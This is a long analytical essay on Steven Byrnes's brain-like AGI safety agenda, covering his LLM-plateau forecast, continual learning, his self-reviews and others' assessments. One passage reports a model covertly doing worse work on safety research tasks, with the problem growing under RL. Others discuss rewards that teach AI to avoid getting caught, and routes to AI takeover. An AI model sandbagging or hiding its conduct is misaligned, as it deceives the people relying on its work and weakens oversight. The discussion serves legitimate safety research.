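On this account, developers can therefore use RL to make an LLM more competent, but the training also makes it less nice. Byrnes doesn't know whether better methods could avoid this loss entirely. An LLM would need far more of this training to reach superintelligence, so he would expect it to be dangerous. A brain-like AGI would be more dangerous still, because it would have no imitated kindness to begin with.

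A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that an optimist could accept much of the post's argument and still expect a good outcome, because an LLM might become a powerful planner through RL and keep human-like goals from having started out imitating humans. Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs with RL to become such powerful planners at all, and the commenter thought he had underemphasized this important disagreement.

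The evidence on niceness is mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that, by several measures, models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without admitting it, and that the problem grew during RL. This fits Byrnes's expectation that RL erodes honesty. But OpenAI also linked the behaviour to the model's ethical doubts about the work, which sounds more like a person quietly holding back on work they object to than a ruthless pursuit of reward.

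### Learning after training ends

Imitation might still lead to AGI if a model could copy how people learn as well as what they know. Byrnes argues against this in his March 2026 post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Continual learning is learning that continues after initial training. An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. Some people hope to compensate with written notes or a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can consult at once.

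Byrnes thinks they mistake a failure to build new knowledge for a failure to keep track of information. No system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert they could become by 35, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He imagines sealing a group of human-level geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, then opening it to find new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think LLMs with fixed weights could produce anything similar, however much text they could consult.

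Byrnes explains why with an Atari game. A program starts with random settings and learns to play Breakout over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes. An LLM-style model learns to predict the program's moves. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play another 10 million moves. Byrnes says the model would not keep improving or discover strategies that the program never used, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but he thinks the only practical way to get the results of a large learning algorithm is to run that algorithm. He allows that a real model can imitate a few steps of learning, perhaps as much as a person could learn in a minute.

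The main critic in the comments replied that an LLM can write notes to itself while it works, and so build up an understanding over many steps. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from an LLM's training data and then give it the best textbooks on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes argues that the model, with its weights unchanged, would have to work through this whole chain again each time it produced a word, and that its notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. Nobody has run the experiment, but he predicts that the model could never extend the subject, whereas a person with the same books could do so after some weeks or months of study.

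The critic agreed that the LLMs of the time would fail, but not that all future ones must. RL could teach a model to write explanations that suit it, notice when one hasn't helped and try another. This might be slow and messy, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The critic added that automating AI research might not require learning anything so deeply, because many improvements are available to anyone who understands the existing ideas.

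Several readers thought the limit came from the transformer, the standard LLM design, rather than from imitation. One of them trained a small network of a different type to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training examples lasted 50 rounds, but the network went on learning until the 100th. This is a toy problem. Byrnes had already told another reader that such networks could imitate learning in principle, but he doesn't believe this could work at the scale AGI would need.

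A more serious threat to his prediction is that developers don't have to keep the weights fixed. They could let a model work on hard problems, train it on its best results and repeat. One critic had long argued that notes and context were not enough, but now leaned towards thinking that occasional retraining would be enough, and admitted that the older view had led to worse predictions. Some alignment researchers plan for this. They expect developers to give LLMs continual learning and better control over their own work. They consider this the most likely route to an AI that could take over, though they accept that a brain-like system might reach that point first.

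Byrnes doubts that a closed system of LLMs could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. A reader cited a mathematical system from two days earlier that seemed to be a step in that direction. Byrnes pointed out that it depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before such programs existed. He ended by saying that time would tell.

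If retraining worked, Byrnes would say that the new learning came from the retraining code, not from imitation. That answer would fit his March post, which he says is not an argument that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. But it would make his prediction of a plateau very hard to refute, especially if he also counts successful rivals as having converged on brain-like methods. The source of such a system's motives matters most for his agenda. If an extended LLM could found and run a company while its motives still came mostly from human text, developers would have reached AGI without needing the reward function he is looking for.

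### The record of late 2026

In July 2026, Byrnes wrote that he had not seen an LLM master a subject arbitrarily far from anything humans had thought about just because a program could check its answers. He considered it an open question whether one could. By then, LLMs had produced some notable mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, and a commenter argued that mathematical discoveries usually rearrange familiar ideas anyway.

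Byrnes replied by comparing two ways of learning something new. A teenager who takes a first course in number theory and eventually masters the Langlands program, a large set of connected conjectures in modern mathematics, needs years and ends up with notes that her younger self could not have understood. Mathematicians who study an LLM's proof are more like someone hearing a stranger's name, because they can quickly fit the proof into what they already know. Byrnes doesn't think RL is limited to such results in principle. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. Another commenter objected that few subjects suit this kind of training as well as Go does.

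Much stronger results followed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean community certified it the next day. An entry in *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, relays an account by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. He said OpenAI researchers had told him that an internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under smooth forcing.

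These proofs show that LLMs can work out things that no human had. Byrnes can still say that they used human concepts, and his comparison suggests a way to check. If experts need years of study to understand the Riemann proof, as if they were entering a new field, he is wrong about what LLMs can invent. If they can absorb it quickly, his distinction holds but matters less, since a machine that can settle the hardest questions people have posed is extremely powerful even if it never poses its own. The proof also doesn't closely match his sealed data centre, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

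The pace of progress counts more directly against "any day now". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In *AI #194* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the report one of the week's three big stories. A week later, in *AI #195*, he wrote that if the trends continued, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

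The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics.

Some forecasters had expected even faster progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found no plateau, but measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power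 and staff.

None of this shows that an LLM could pass Byrnes's company test. METR's estimate covers tasks that somebody has already specified, whereas a founder has to choose the tasks and keep learning about one business for years. Byrnes doesn't think METR's eight-hour programming tasks require any real learning. He compares an LLM to a person who has spent 100 years reading code day and night and can now do such jobs by recombining what they know. The results also leave open whether the brain's algorithm is more powerful than an LLM and whether a system that used it would be harder to align.

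LLMs affect Byrnes's timeline even if he is right that they will plateau before AGI. LLMs that speed up AI research could help someone find a brain-like algorithm sooner, which would leave Byrnes less time to find a reward function for it.

### The hedge without the forecast

Under the diplomatic argument, someone who thinks LLMs will probably reach AGI can still want Byrnes to continue his work. Its value is roughly the chance that brain-like AGI arrives while humans still need a plan for it, multiplied by how much the work would help in that case. Even if the chance is only one in ten, the work could be worth doing, because so few people are doing it and the outcome could be catastrophic.

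But the value of the hedge depends partly on which kind of AGI comes first. If LLMs reach AGI first and turn against people, a good reward function for some later system won't help. If they reach it first and are trustworthy, they could probably work on the reward function much faster than Byrnes can. The hedge is most valuable if brain-like AGI comes first, or if LLMs become good enough to help invent it but not to make it safe.

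Some of his work could also be useful if AGI does develop from LLMs. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he calls it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes obvious problems, since companies plan to use more. The more an LLM's behaviour comes from RL, the more his warnings about rewards that teach an AI not to get caught would apply to it. Whether his theory of social instincts would carry over is less clear, because he developed it for a system that learns its desires from reward throughout its life.

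In July, Byrnes wrote that there should be far more work on the risk that LLMs could cause human extinction, even though he leans towards thinking they couldn't. He is confident that they could not go on to invent technology centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy. But he also called brain-like AGI scarier, more neglected and more likely to be the source of catastrophe. He can defend "more neglected" even if LLMs don't plateau, but "more likely" depends on a plateau that the events of 2026 have made harder to believe in.

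## How Byrnes grades himself, and how others have judged the work

Each of the first three reviews ends with plans for the next year. The table compares them with what Byrnes later reported.

| Review | What he planned | What he later reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Carry on dividing his time as he had since the summer | No review for 2023, and no such breakdown in the 2024 review |
| 2022 | Spend more time inventing theories of social instincts and checking them against the literature | A proposed circuit, published in November 2024 |
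| 2022 | Write a follow-up to his post on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs | At the end of 2025, he was still going back and forth on whether to change the original post |
| 2024 | Think about the big picture of safe AGI | Done, except for a post on scenarios with many AGIs, which he gave up |
| 2024 | Then probably go back to neuroscience | Not by the end of 2025, apart from some side projects |
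| 2024 | Probably turn some posts into a peer-reviewed neuroscience paper in spring 2025 | A preprint of the introductory series, but no journal paper |
| 2024 | Continue teaching and outreach | Two podcast interviews, a revised talk, two conferences, a workshop and a newsletter |
| 2025 | Solve technical alignment for brain-like AGI or prove that no solution exists, or make progress towards either | In July 2026, a tentative favourite plan that he hated and expected to fail |
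| 2025 | Work out what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do | Long notes in July 2026, with three ways it might go wrong |
| 2025 | Return to the question of whether good desires survive continual learning | A partial correction of his earlier view, in the same notes |

Byrnes mostly does what he says he will do. The clearest exception is the neuroscience paper, the only plan with a date and the only one that needed outside approval. He had called it only probable, and he doesn't say in his 2025 review what became of it. The preprint gave people something to cite, but it didn't have to pass peer review.

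Most of the other plans were hard to fail. Byrnes expected to return to neuroscience only after thinking hard about what he wanted from it, so staying away for another year was consistent with that plan. His main plan for 2026 allowed for a solution, a proof that none exists, or progress towards either, so almost anything he learned about alignment would count.

He also didn't write a review at the end of 2023, when it would have been natural to grade his first plan. Such a review would probably have presented the status drive he had proposed that December as its main result, but he began to retreat from that proposal within weeks.

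### What he counts as progress

Byrnes judges his work mainly by how much less confused he is. In the 2025 review he calls this "deconfusion", a common word among safety researchers for making a subject clear enough to ask sensible questions about it. This is a reasonable aim when studying a machine that doesn't exist yet, because researchers need to be able to state a problem before they can solve it. But a wrong theory can make him feel less confused just as a right one can, and other people can't easily check the result.

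In 2025 Byrnes kept a list of things he had learned since 2024. He describes its entries as things that "I (think I) know now", but he doesn't print the list in the review. If he had published a dated copy, readers could have gone back a year or two later and counted how many entries he still believed. Instead, they have to work out from his posts what he thought he had learned.

He also says the terms he coined or started using that year are now "indispensable" to him for thinking about reward functions. Their usefulness to him doesn't show that the claims he makes with them are true. In July 2026, for example, he was still using "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" but had changed his mind about how under-sculpting relates to kindness. A better test would be whether other researchers can use the terms to find something he missed.

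Byrnes also organises his reviews around the posts he has published. The 2024 review ends with a sorted list of them, and in 2025 he grouped most of them under his eight "thrusts". Counting posts, usually a poor way to measure research, makes some sense here because he wants the future builders of brain-like AGI to find a literature "full of clear explanations and viable ideas". Each good post adds to the explanations, even in a year when he has no viable idea to explain.

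His loose standards also leave room for detours. Out of curiosity, he read a book on nature and nurture by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer over the winter break of 2024, then spent a week in January thinking about heritability. He admits that this doesn't sound very relevant to alignment, but says the week has "borne a lot of fruit", though he doesn't say what it led to.

The first three reviews give no target dates for finishing any part of the main research and no estimate of how likely it is to succeed. In 2025 Byrnes wondered why so many alignment researchers were more optimistic than he was, some giving humanity a 50% chance or better of surviving superintelligence. In a footnote, he compared his own outlook to the point three quarters of the way through a film when the hero has lost his powers and is stuck in another dimension, the villain is stronger than ever, and the audience can't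 see how the writers will resolve it. The joke is clearly gloomy, but readers can't tell from it whether he had become more or less hopeful since the year before.

Byrnes says so when he gives up a line of work. He left neuroscience because he sensed diminishing returns. He dropped the post on scenarios with many AGIs because his notes had left him confused, and because he had come to expect that one system would dominate, which made the subject "probably moot". These reasons are sensible, but he gave them when he made the decisions, and he does not say in any of the first three reviews what would make him abandon the whole agenda. This is a serious gap because so much depends on his forecast that LLMs will plateau.

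A detailed schedule would probably have been wrong, because many of the leads Byrnes followed in 2024 went nowhere and he couldn't have known beforehand which ones would. But he has already listed the parts of a solution, and each December he could say which of them he expects to have in draft a year later. This would take very little time, and readers could then compare his progress with what he expected.

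### From circuits to alignment

In 2022 Byrnes's main project was to find out which circuits underlie human social instincts and how they work. By 2025 it was to solve alignment. The two projects had the same purpose, but they succeed or fail in very different ways.

There is a strong case that this was an honest change of mind. He announced the change in the 2024 review, before he made it, and he had studied the circuits only for the sake of AGI safety. The new work was also harder and less enjoyable. He writes that he went "into the mud" because alignment is "where the utils are" (a "util" is a joking unit of good done). He had just had his best year in neuroscience, so someone who mainly wanted to look successful would have stayed there.

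Byrnes paused the circuits project just before its hardest step, the experiments he had long suspected were impossible in people, so its account of the brain was neither confirmed nor refuted. He then used that account as the starting point for his alignment plans.

His reasons seem good to me, and he gave them early enough for anyone to object, so I see little reason to accuse him of moving the goalposts. But the change made failure harder to see.

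Readers can't tell from the reviews whether the circuits project succeeded. Byrnes came closest to grading it in the 2024 post itself, where he said how confident he was in each part. In 2025 he also published excerpts from his neuroscience to-do list, in case readers wanted to "pick up one of the balls that I've dropped".

### A plan with odds and a duration

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reports on his work very differently. In *The Plan* (2022), published about two weeks before Byrnes's first review, he looks back at his research plan from the previous year. He had given it "better than a 50/50 chance" of working before AGI killed everyone. Privately, he had guessed that it would take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for making the theory work in practice. A year later, he thought he was on schedule and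 had seven years left.

Wentworth also reports that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding "natural abstractions" in simulated environments by mid-2022, but this "basically didn't happen". Natural abstractions are high-level concepts that he expects many different minds to share. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to find them in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and failed, though a more limited version worked well in an image-generating neural network. He had spent a lot of time training new researchers and had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year. He called accepting so many invitations a mistake and now turns most of them down.

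He also saw a warning sign in his theory being ahead of schedule while its application was behind, which can mean that a theory is losing touch with reality. He thought the gap was still too small to worry about. Byrnes had set no schedule for either theory or tests, so he could hardly have found a warning like this in his own record. Byrnes's description of wading through mud gives a better idea of what the year felt like, but there is no earlier estimate to compare it with.

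Wentworth's numbers are less informative than they look, however, because a plan with a 50% chance of success can fail even if the estimate was right. He based his claim to be on schedule mostly on a gut feeling about his rate of progress, much as Byrnes does. The missed milestone is more useful because he could check it within a year and explain why he missed it. He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks, a prediction outsiders could check by the end of 2024.

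Wentworth had wanted developers to aim for an AI that learns human values directly, but he came to think that an AI willing to accept correction might be worth considering as an earlier target. His daily work stayed the same, because he looks for problems that stand in the way of many possible targets. Byrnes, by contrast, kept the same ultimate aim but changed most of his daily work. His approach lets him respond more quickly to what he learns, but it also makes it easier to leave something half tested.

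One reader of *The Plan* wrote that annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach to alignment had been "sorely lacking". Byrnes's reviews could be praised for filling the same gap, since most researchers never publish their plans in a form that lets outsiders see which ones they dropped.

### How he gets corrected

Byrnes is better at recording his mistakes than at setting tests in advance. The 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research* begins with links to all three earlier reviews, so readers can find his old plans. Every post in the introductory series has a changelog at the bottom. In 2022 he said he was proud of finding errors in the series, and he invited readers who thought he shouldn't be to argue in the comments.

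Byrnes has changed his mind more than once about the fourth chapter of his valence series, which introduced the status drive. He replaced it once, listed "an important correction" to the replacement in the 2025 review, and later told readers they could probably skip the chapter. His openness about each change makes his work easier to trust in one way. But the chapter was about why people want to be liked and admired, which is also the subject of his later theory of Approval Reward, so these revisions are a reason to expect further changes to that theory.

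Some of the most important corrections happen before publication. Seth Herd, Byrnes's colleague at Astera, found a critical mistake in an early draft of the two posts on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them completely. He doesn't say what the mistake was. Those posts introduced Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, on which his 2026 work depends, so Herd's feedback had a large effect on the agenda. Byrnes's willingness to listen is reassuring, but the episode also shows how much a researcher working largely alone depends on having the right people read his drafts.

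Readers also influence what he works on. Byrnes says that Sharmake Farah's patient, sceptical questions in comment threads led directly to two of his 2025 posts, including *Self-dialogue*. He has since regularly written dialogues with himself when he is stuck, and finds them surprisingly useful. They force him to state both sides of an argument, but they can't add knowledge he doesn't already have.

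In 2025 he also began showing almost all his finished drafts to LLMs, asking them to look for mistakes, unexplained jargon and passages to cut. He found their advice "still usually bad", though some of it was useful. He didn't use them to help him think through new research.

Byrnes regularly invites readers to tell him if he should spend his time differently, but this has led to little public argument. In a comment on the 2024 review, one reader asked for more on scenarios with many AGIs and for his opinion of Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how groups of cells act together to build bodies. Byrnes said he hadn't found Levin's work useful for his own. He prefers to think about competing AGIs using ordinary ideas such as incentives, externalities and bureaucracy, and doubts that he or anyone else needs a grand framework, though he added that he might not know what he was missing.

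In a comment on the 2025 review, a reader suggested a third type of plan. Researchers would find a way to prove what goals a small neural network has, train such networks to evaluate and correct the goals of other AIs, and build them into an AGI from the beginning as "safety workers". This proposal adds to Byrnes's agenda rather than challenging it. People who think the whole approach is a mistake may not read his reviews, or may not want to take the time to explain why. Byrnes did look for such disagreements when he prepared the two "Foom & Doom" posts.

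### What others think of the work

In a footnote to the 2025 review, Byrnes writes that practically everyone working on safe AGI thinks many or even most of the others have projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. He thinks this about many people and supposes they think it about him, but he adds, with "nervous laughter", that he is correct.

A commenter replied that Byrnes's work didn't make the situation worse, and wondered whether he thought the same of theirs. Byrnes said his gut reaction was to cheer the commenter on, but this might be "more tribal affiliation than considered opinion". On reflection, he said he didn't know, because the work was outside his area. The same caution applies to much of the praise he receives, since few people who follow AI safety can judge claims about the hypothalamus.

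In one of the more substantial assessments, a reviewer on LessWrong describes Byrnes's goal as reverse-engineering the human utility function, or at least its central features. The reviewer finds the programme interesting and potentially very useful, but doubts that it will produce an explicit representation that programmers could put into an AI. This doubt only partly applies, because Byrnes is looking for the innate drives, not everything an adult wants. But he does want to express those drives in pseudocode, and so far he has no version he would recommend to a programmer.

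The same reviewer hopes the work will connect more directly with the mathematical theory of agents, such as the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to give alignment a rigorous basis in learning theory. The reviewer admits this would be hard, but some of Byrnes's arguments could benefit from it. For instance, a formal model could show where his argument that certain rewards lead to scheming stops working. The model could also end up having little to do with real brains and machines, a danger Wentworth noticed in his own results.

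Another reader, who called the research "brilliant", gave a historical argument for it. The neural-network researchers of the 1980s took inspiration from the brain, and their approach eventually led to systems like GPT-4, while approaches based on pure logic did less well. If copying the brain worked for intelligence, the reader argued, it may also be the shortest route to giving an AI human values. The comparison is encouraging, but those researchers could try many designs, most of them only loosely like a brain, and keep whatever worked. Byrnes thinks the builders of a powerful AGI won't be able to experiment so freely, and one of his worries is a reward function that only loosely resembles human kindness.

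The largely admiring essay in Asterisk brought his theory of the brain to a wider audience, but its author thought the details were far from validated. Surveys of the field are less helpful for judging the research. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, the compilers went through every Alignment Forum post of the year, which would include those Byrnes published there. They say they are not specialists in almost any of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. One organisation complained that its entry gave invented titles for three of its publications and listed a critique that didn't seem to exist. Such a survey is useful for finding out who works on what, but two hours is barely enough to read a few of Byrnes's longer posts and too little to check the neuroscience.

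Byrnes most needs an assessment from neuroscientists. Their published disagreements about whether the cortex learns from scratch bear on his premise, but they don't test the circuit he built on it. He had a long public argument in 2025 with Konrad Kording, a computational neuroscientist, but it was about a paper on AI and the future of work that Kording wrote with the economist Ioana Marinescu. Submitting a paper about the circuit to a journal would have put his central neuroscience claims in front of neuroscientist referees, so the missing paper is a bigger loss than its single line in the table suggests.
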